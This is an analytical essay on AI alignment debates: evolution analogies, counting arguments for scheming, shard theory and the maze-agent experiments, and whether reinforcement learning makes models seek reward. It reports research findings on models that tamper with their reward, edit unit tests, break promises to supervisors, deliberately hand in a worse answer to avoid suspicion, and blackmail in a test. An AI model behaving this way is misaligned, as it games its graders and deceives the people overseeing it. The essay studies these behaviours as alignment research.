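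The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and the win prompted Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, argued that AIs doing AI research would resemble people building a culture to train their children. He also thought that evolution must provide some evidence, because everyone would be more hopeful about AI if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes.

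Pope's reply to Mowshowitz put the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that optimization has a general tendency to produce such jumps. Soares's argument needs

P(human jump | G) ≈ 1 and P(human jump | not G) ≈ 0

Pope thinks the second probability is also close to 1, because culture would have caused the jump anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the jump gives no reason to believe in G.

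Both of them can be nearly right. If the second probability is 0.99, a history with no jump would have refuted G, as Mowshowitz's example suggests, but the jump that did happen raises an even chance of G only to 1/(1 + 0.99), or 50.3%. If the second probability is 0.5, the jump raises it to 67%. So the disagreement is about how likely culture was to produce the jump by itself. Mowshowitz agreed that if the outcome was nearly inevitable, people should argue about the mechanisms and stop citing evolution, but he doubted that it was.

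### The space of possible minds

On the podcast, Yudkowsky described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope calls this extremely misleading because the designs people could build in the near future fill very little of the sphere. He argues that few learning processes work well, and that the best AI systems have come to resemble the brain in learning mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement learning. Most of their data is human writing, which makes them even more similar to people.

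The supply of data also makes some goals easier to teach than others. Yudkowsky's test of alignment is to get an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cell without destroying the world. Pope objects that no upbringing could make a person care only about that, and that there are no examples of anyone doing it. There are plenty of examples of people being helpful or acting on human values. Pope doesn't want a technique that works equally well for every goal, because it would make a paperclip maximizer easy to build.

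Pope cites an experiment as evidence that training produces a narrow range of networks. Researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by adjusting 40 numbers instead of the network's nearly 30 million. The networks this method can produce form a space of at most 40 dimensions. Pope notes that ordinary training is much less restricted, but he still expects the networks it produces to form a space with few dimensions.

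The experiment shows only that a good solution lies in a small space around one training path, because the researchers chose the 40 directions by first training the network normally and recording how its weights moved. It leaves open whether separate runs end up in the same space. A space with few dimensions can also contain very different goals, as the example of the baby with only two weights shows. Pope's other example is more relevant to separate runs. Researchers have connected parts of networks from different runs and found that they work together, so the networks must represent their inputs in similar ways. But two agents can share a concept of diamonds even if only one of them wants diamonds, so similar representations don't establish similar goals.

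Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction about human data. An actor can play a drunk convincingly without drinking, and they expect a model to predict friendly people without becoming friendly. This is possible, but an actor already has a life and motives apart from the role, while a network starts with random weights. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain where the network's other motives would come from.

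The number of possible goals is also the basis of an argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training to gain power later. The argument is that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and few would make it sincerely well behaved, so an AI that behaves well is probably scheming. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine learning researcher, objected that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. A network trained to tell cats from dogs could label 20 new pictures in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. All of these fit the training data and only one is entirely correct, yet networks often do well on new pictures.

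Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things and should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce each behavior. Simple behaviors have many more of these. By that count, networks should generalize, and a counting argument for scheming could still work. The reply is sound, but it implies that a long list of bad goals proves little. Anyone making the argument now has to show that schemers are simpler, or take up more of the space of weights, than models that are sincerely well behaved.

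### Rockets, ciphers and networks

Yudkowsky often compares alignment to computer security and rocketry, where one overlooked flaw can ruin everything. Pope thinks machine learning is unlike either. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and lose little performance. They can also train a model on several tasks separately, then add the resulting weight changes together to get a model that is good at more than one of them. A rocket would fail if its parts were swapped. In cryptography, programmers protect a stored password by adding random text to it before scrambling it, and adding the text afterward instead makes the protection nearly useless.

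Pope also caught a mistake by Yudkowsky, who had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, were too finicky to have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said that they did work on the first try, in less than a day.

All this is good evidence that networks tolerate errors, as judged by what researchers measure, but weaker evidence about their goals. A network could keep its accuracy after someone swaps two layers and still act differently in one rare situation, which would hardly change its average score.

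Pope also argues that security differs from AI training because it involves an opponent. A defense that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't search for ways around it. Users do try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but a chatbot doesn't normally seek out inputs that would make it break them. Extreme pain or starvation could make any decent person act badly, and Pope doesn't count that as misalignment. He judges alignment by whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations.

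Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would itself be an opponent, but answers that a hostile AI that doesn't exist yet can't sabotage current research, and that the aim is never to create one. This is reasonable for one model, but developers train many. If each of 100 successive models had an independent 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that none of them would be hostile is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Pope suggests comparing several training runs to catch failures, which helps only if the runs don't all fail in the same way. A hostile model that helped to train or check its successors could also sabotage that work.

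Errors can also grow without any hostile intent. In his exchange with Pope, Mowshowitz considered a model that repeatedly trains on whichever of its own outputs a classifier prefers. He expected the model to learn the classifier's flaws and later rounds to amplify them. Turner's case against robust grading depends on a similar concern about searching for high scores, so a shard theorist can't easily dismiss Mowshowitz's concern.

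### When does good behavior count as evidence?

Yudkowsky first replied that Pope's essay was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest part. Pope said he most wanted a reply about evolution. Yudkowsky instead corrected Pope's reading of a remark about AIs that improve themselves, saying he had meant only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. He was also surprised that Pope had chosen to criticize an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and suggested picking an item from the *AGI Ruin* list. Pope had already written a post on the list's item about evolution seven months earlier, and it had attracted less than 5% as many comments as the new essay got in a day.

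Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about how to reason about machines that nobody has built. Pope and Turner want anyone who makes a prediction to explain which rewards and updates would make it true. In 2001, for example, Bill Hibbard proposed training AIs to value human happiness by rewarding them when people smile or otherwise seem happy. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he says that Yudkowsky's objection depends on an unproven belief about what reinforcement learning does to an agent. Nobody has a test that would settle whether that belief is true, whereas breaking a cipher proves that it is insecure. Pope adds that learning theorists once had good theoretical reasons to expect, wrongly, that very large networks would memorize their data and fail on anything new.

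Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) defends the use of theory with a parable. The spokesperson for an investment scheme says that every past investor got back 144% of their money after two years, so future investors will too, and that any doubts are mere theorizing. But an honest fund and a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money would have the same record. Predicting future payments from past ones requires a theory about who runs the fund. Likewise, an AI too weak to consider deceiving anyone and an AI hiding its plans might both behave well. Yudkowsky doesn't think the longer argument is always right, and he accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes best, as with the mass of an electron.

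The parable's logic is right. When two hypotheses predict an observation equally well, the observation can't favor either, and Pope used the same reasoning against the evolution analogy. But few of Yudkowsky's opponents argue like the spokesperson. A later reviewer of the essay looked for someone who did in 2024 and found nobody. Pope doesn't argue that way either. His optimism rests on a theory of how rewards and data form values, so the parable doesn't apply to his main argument.

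### The charge that MIRI's case can't be tested

The dispute sharpened after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, which argues that AIs built with anything like current methods would acquire alien preferences and kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize replied that a theory of training ought to predict something about the AIs that already exist. They repeated the objection that gradient descent adjusts a network directly. They added that trainers do get what they train for, in the sense that children raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it.

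The book's online material does cite six kinds of misconduct by existing AIs, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of alien drives predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices, and rare ones. The list is weak evidence for either side, because a model trained on human writing would probably misbehave in human ways whatever it wanted.

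Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behavior little weight because companies train their models until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a coworker who brings in cookies of planning to poison the office. The examples of the coworker and the fraudulent investment fund differ only in what people already know. People know a lot about coworkers, and they know that funds that never lose money tend to be frauds. They know much less about what training puts into a network.

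If misconduct is evidence for the theory of alien drives, good conduct must be at least weak evidence against it. Suppose a model with alien drives would fail a certain test 20% of the time and a model with good values 5% of the time. A failure multiplies the odds of alien drives by 4, and a pass multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so about eight independent passes would cancel one failure. If models with alien drives can recognize the test and hide those drives, they might also pass 95% of the time, and a pass then wouldn't be evidence either way. The theory is therefore falsifiable in principle, but its defenders need to say in advance which tests a model could fake and how often they expect a model with alien drives to fail the others.

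In reply to a January 2026 crosspost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that there are good reasons to expect the worst behavior only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behavior in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought it didn't matter whether an AI's preferences were alien, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. This is a good objection to Barnett and colleagues, who treat humanlike failings as reassuring.

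They also reject the book's premise that developers get only one try. They expect AIs to pass through a stage like Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but unable to take over the world, in which people can find and fix problems. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay from April of that year, similarly argues that the methods used on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers can handle each smaller step between versions. A commenter replied that small steps don't help once a model is capable enough to see that its own values favor waiting for a safe moment to act. Another noted that Anthropic's assessments of its models depend partly on the models being unable to hide their misalignment, and argued that this assumption was becoming less reliable.

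## What experiments show about the goals of trained networks

Shard theory predicts that a network trained on reward will have several goals, each active in some situations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such goals in an agent that runs through mazes to find cheese. Turner proposed and supervised the project.

### Cheese and corners

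Another group had already trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 25 squares at the top right during training, so heading for the corner worked almost as well as heading for the cheese. Mini and colleagues then moved the cheese and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

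A statistical model that used only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removes more than a third of the errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to it. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese placed in areas of different sizes.

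The effect of straight-line distance is some evidence that the agent has separate goals. An agent with one fixed ranking, which gives some value to the cheese and some to the corner and subtracts a little for every step, would also choose differently in different mazes. But its choices should depend on the length of the walk, not on how close the cheese looks through a wall. Shard theory's account, in which a tendency switches on when cheese appears nearby, fits better. This evidence isn't decisive, because a network that sees the maze as an image might just be bad at judging the length of a walk.

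The researchers also looked inside the network, which represents the maze about halfway through as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. They found 11 channels whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their values with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

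Changing a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the agent past the real cheese to a spot the researchers had picked. This didn't work for every spot, and it was harder for spots far from the agent's usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

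In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In contrast, they could strengthen the pull of the corner but not weaken it. If the network represented each goal as a single adjustable quantity, they should have been able to change it in both directions.

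So one network can have two goals, and its surroundings help determine which one it pursues. This supports shard theory, but only modestly, because the network is small, never has to examine its own values, and was chosen because it was already known to pursue the wrong thing. Reaching the corner is also the kind of accidental goal that Yudkowsky expects. Soares had warned that an AI trained to want diamonds would pick up goals that resemble the intended one, and Turner had asked why the intended goal couldn't exist alongside them. The two kinds of goal do coexist in the maze network, but when the agent has to choose between the cheese and the corner, it still fails to get the cheese more than a quarter of the time.

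### Does training on reward make an AI want reward?

A more worrying possibility than an agent that wants something in the maze, such as cheese or a corner, is one that wants the reward itself. In 2022 Turner argued against treating this as the normal result of reinforcement learning, and he later separated three claims. The first is that the definition of reward doesn't make it a trained agent's goal. The second is that in realistic settings a reward function doesn't represent a goal at all, since its role is to shape the network. The third is that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't in fact care mainly about reward. The first two follow fairly directly from the policy gradient update, but the third is a prediction that could be wrong even if the others are right.

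Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste is rewarding, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person wasn't thinking about reward, there is no thought about reward to strengthen. Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, so selection alone doesn't show that an agent will want reward. An AI that already cares about putting trash away also has a reason not to seize its own reward button, because it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into an AI that no longer puts trash away.

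People are an awkward example for Turner, though. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward (for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward). In a footnote, he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't think pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

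The argument also has a limited scope. Some agents learn to predict reward and then choose the plan with the highest prediction, so expected reward affects every decision. Turner added a note in 2023 saying he meant policy gradient methods without a learned model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the plan it expects to bring the most reward, would take control of its reward. For real systems, he suspects that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through plans. Leaving out agents that plan by predicted reward is a gap in the argument, although an agent can also plan toward something else, as the child with the juice does.

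By 2025, language models were cheating on coding tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He answered that "reward hacking" refers to two different behaviors. One is satisfying a task in an unintended way, such as by hardcoding the answers to unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), which Turner calls specification gaming. The other is pursuing the reward itself, as when a model rewrites its reward function to return the largest possible number. Only the second would contradict his prediction, and he thought nearly all the cases people had seen were specification gaming.

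Turner's main evidence was Sycophancy to Subterfuge, an Anthropic experiment from 2024 that gradually nudged Claude toward modifying its own reward function. Turner counted 8 modifications in about 33,000 trials. He had predicted a low rate, but the rate would also be low if the model wanted reward and either didn't think of editing the code or had learned that editing it was forbidden. Turner acknowledged that the experiment tested only tampering. A model could also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and he knew of no reliable way to test for that. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely, repeating what it has read about AIs, or using reward as a means to something else.

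Turner has withdrawn an argument he made in 2022, that an agent early in its training knows nothing about reward, so other values will already control its behavior by the time it learns what reward is. He was picturing a robot that learns almost everything through reinforcement. But a language model learns about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he used to.

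He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously, and he wrote down what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to meet three conditions:

- The system chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- It learned to do this from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximize reward.
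- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

For a second forecast to come true, someone would also have to show that the behavior didn't come from stories about misbehaving AIs, perhaps by reproducing it in a model that had never read about AI. These conditions are demanding, and the third goes beyond his own definition, which doesn't require a reward optimizer to tamper with anything.

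### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test of the kind that Turner said was missing. If a program grades a model on doing what its users want, and the model does it, observers can't tell from its behavior whether it cares about what the users want or about the grade. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI), therefore changed what the model believed about its grader.

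They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, while users prefer a longer one. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then got ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers measured

gap = (rate of compact style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of compact style when users prefer it)

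A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learns only the grader's taste might assume that users share it. The researchers kept this information out of the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test, and one chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

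To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but it was less successful with the one trained to please users. The researchers then applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, the gap changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

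The more troubling result concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it. The researchers taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. They then counted broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
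|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late version. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, which suggests that it assumed graders reward finished tasks. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

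Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests while being trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In one, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit unit tests.

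Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated training tasks differently from others. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This shows that the representation affects what the model does, but not that the model values reward for its own sake.

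The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method took a lot of adjustment and that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

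### Has Turner's prediction failed?

Turner's condition about the source of the behavior is the easiest to meet. The o3 versions came from a real training run, and the documents described what graders reward without showing any model acting on it. The researchers trained the model further on those documents, but that extra training can't easily explain why the late version reacted much more strongly than the early one.

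His condition about choosing reward over the task is harder to judge. When the late version breaks its promise, it finishes the task and expects a reward, so it doesn't have to choose between them. It comes closest to choosing when it believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. There it breaks its promise only 9% of the time, apparently giving up the task for the reward. But a model might keep a promise for other reasons, and the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. Also, two tests of honesty aren't a diverse set of tasks.

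The o3 experiments don't meet the condition about influencing the reward signal, because they didn't give the model a chance to tamper with its reward. The Redwood models come closer, because they edited unit tests without being told to, and when unit tests determine the reward, editing them is hard to distinguish from editing the reward function. But the published tests didn't offer these models the alternative of a finished task with no reward. Højmark and colleagues also mention a Claude model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was an attempt to deceive whoever does the grading, but one incident doesn't show a reliable preference.

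Turner's formal prediction still holds, but the evidence fits less well with his underlying expectation that values connected with reward would be secondary and fairly weak. At least on these tasks, whether the late version of o3 kept its word depended largely on its beliefs about the grader.

Shard theory can accommodate this increase in reward-seeking fairly easily. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another, and the increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others. A shard theorist would call this tendency a grader shard. The theory becomes less reassuring, however, if one shard grows in so many contexts that it outweighs the rest. Udell hopes that values friendly to people will bargain for a share of the outcome, but this depends on those values having some influence when they conflict with the grader shard.

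The result also supports Yudkowsky's point that training can't correct a bad goal that produces good behavior on every training example. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full reward, so the updates don't penalize its goal. The result is weaker evidence for the claim that an AI's goals will be unpredictable, because researchers had predicted this goal years earlier and could watch it grow during training.

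### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A model might learn a separate habit for each kind of task, or it might learn reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, which comes from *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a mathematical toy model.

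To illustrate why, suppose the baby's policy has a separate weight for each of K tasks, plus one shared weight v for the feature y, "expects a reward". All the weights start at 0, and y is always 1. Every rewarded action adds the same amount to the current task's weight and to v. If the tasks come up equally often, v gets all of the updates and each task's weight gets about 1/K of them. The current task's weight and v influence the baby's choice equally when there is only one task, but with ten tasks v accounts for about 10/11 (91%) of their combined influence.

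If the baby thinks about reward only faintly, so that y is 0.1, then v grows a tenth as fast and each unit of it has a tenth of the effect. So it takes 100 tasks for the shared weight to match a task's own weight. In general, the break-even point is K = 1/y² tasks. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking thoughts dominate even if they are very rare at the start.

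If y is 0, v never changes, however many tasks there are. This is a simple version of Turner's original argument. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and relative success, meaning how much the two rise and fall together. In a small simulated policy, traits that correlated with reward spread even though the reward didn't depend on them, but a trait that no action displayed couldn't spread. Turner had to give up the argument because language models display some reasoning about reward from the beginning.

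The equation applies to anything that becomes more or less common according to its success. Pope might object to borrowing from evolution again, but the equation doesn't depend on genomes or on how organisms learn. It also fits the idea of a shard quite well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is likewise about which "cognitive patterns" in an AI will gain influence, given how common they are at first and how much they contribute to their own selection. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends this vocabulary to other researchers and uses Turner's example of a trash-grabbing routine that switches on when the AI sees trash.

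Variety alone doesn't single out reward-seeking, though. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments. So is trying to do what the user wants. If y stood for "the user wants this", the sums for the baby would be the same. Reward-seeking and trying to do what the user wants earn different rewards only when the grader makes a mistake, and then reward-seeking earns more. To teach a model to care about its users through varied training, a developer therefore has to keep such mistakes rare across all the environments, including those where the model is better at the task than the grader's designer.
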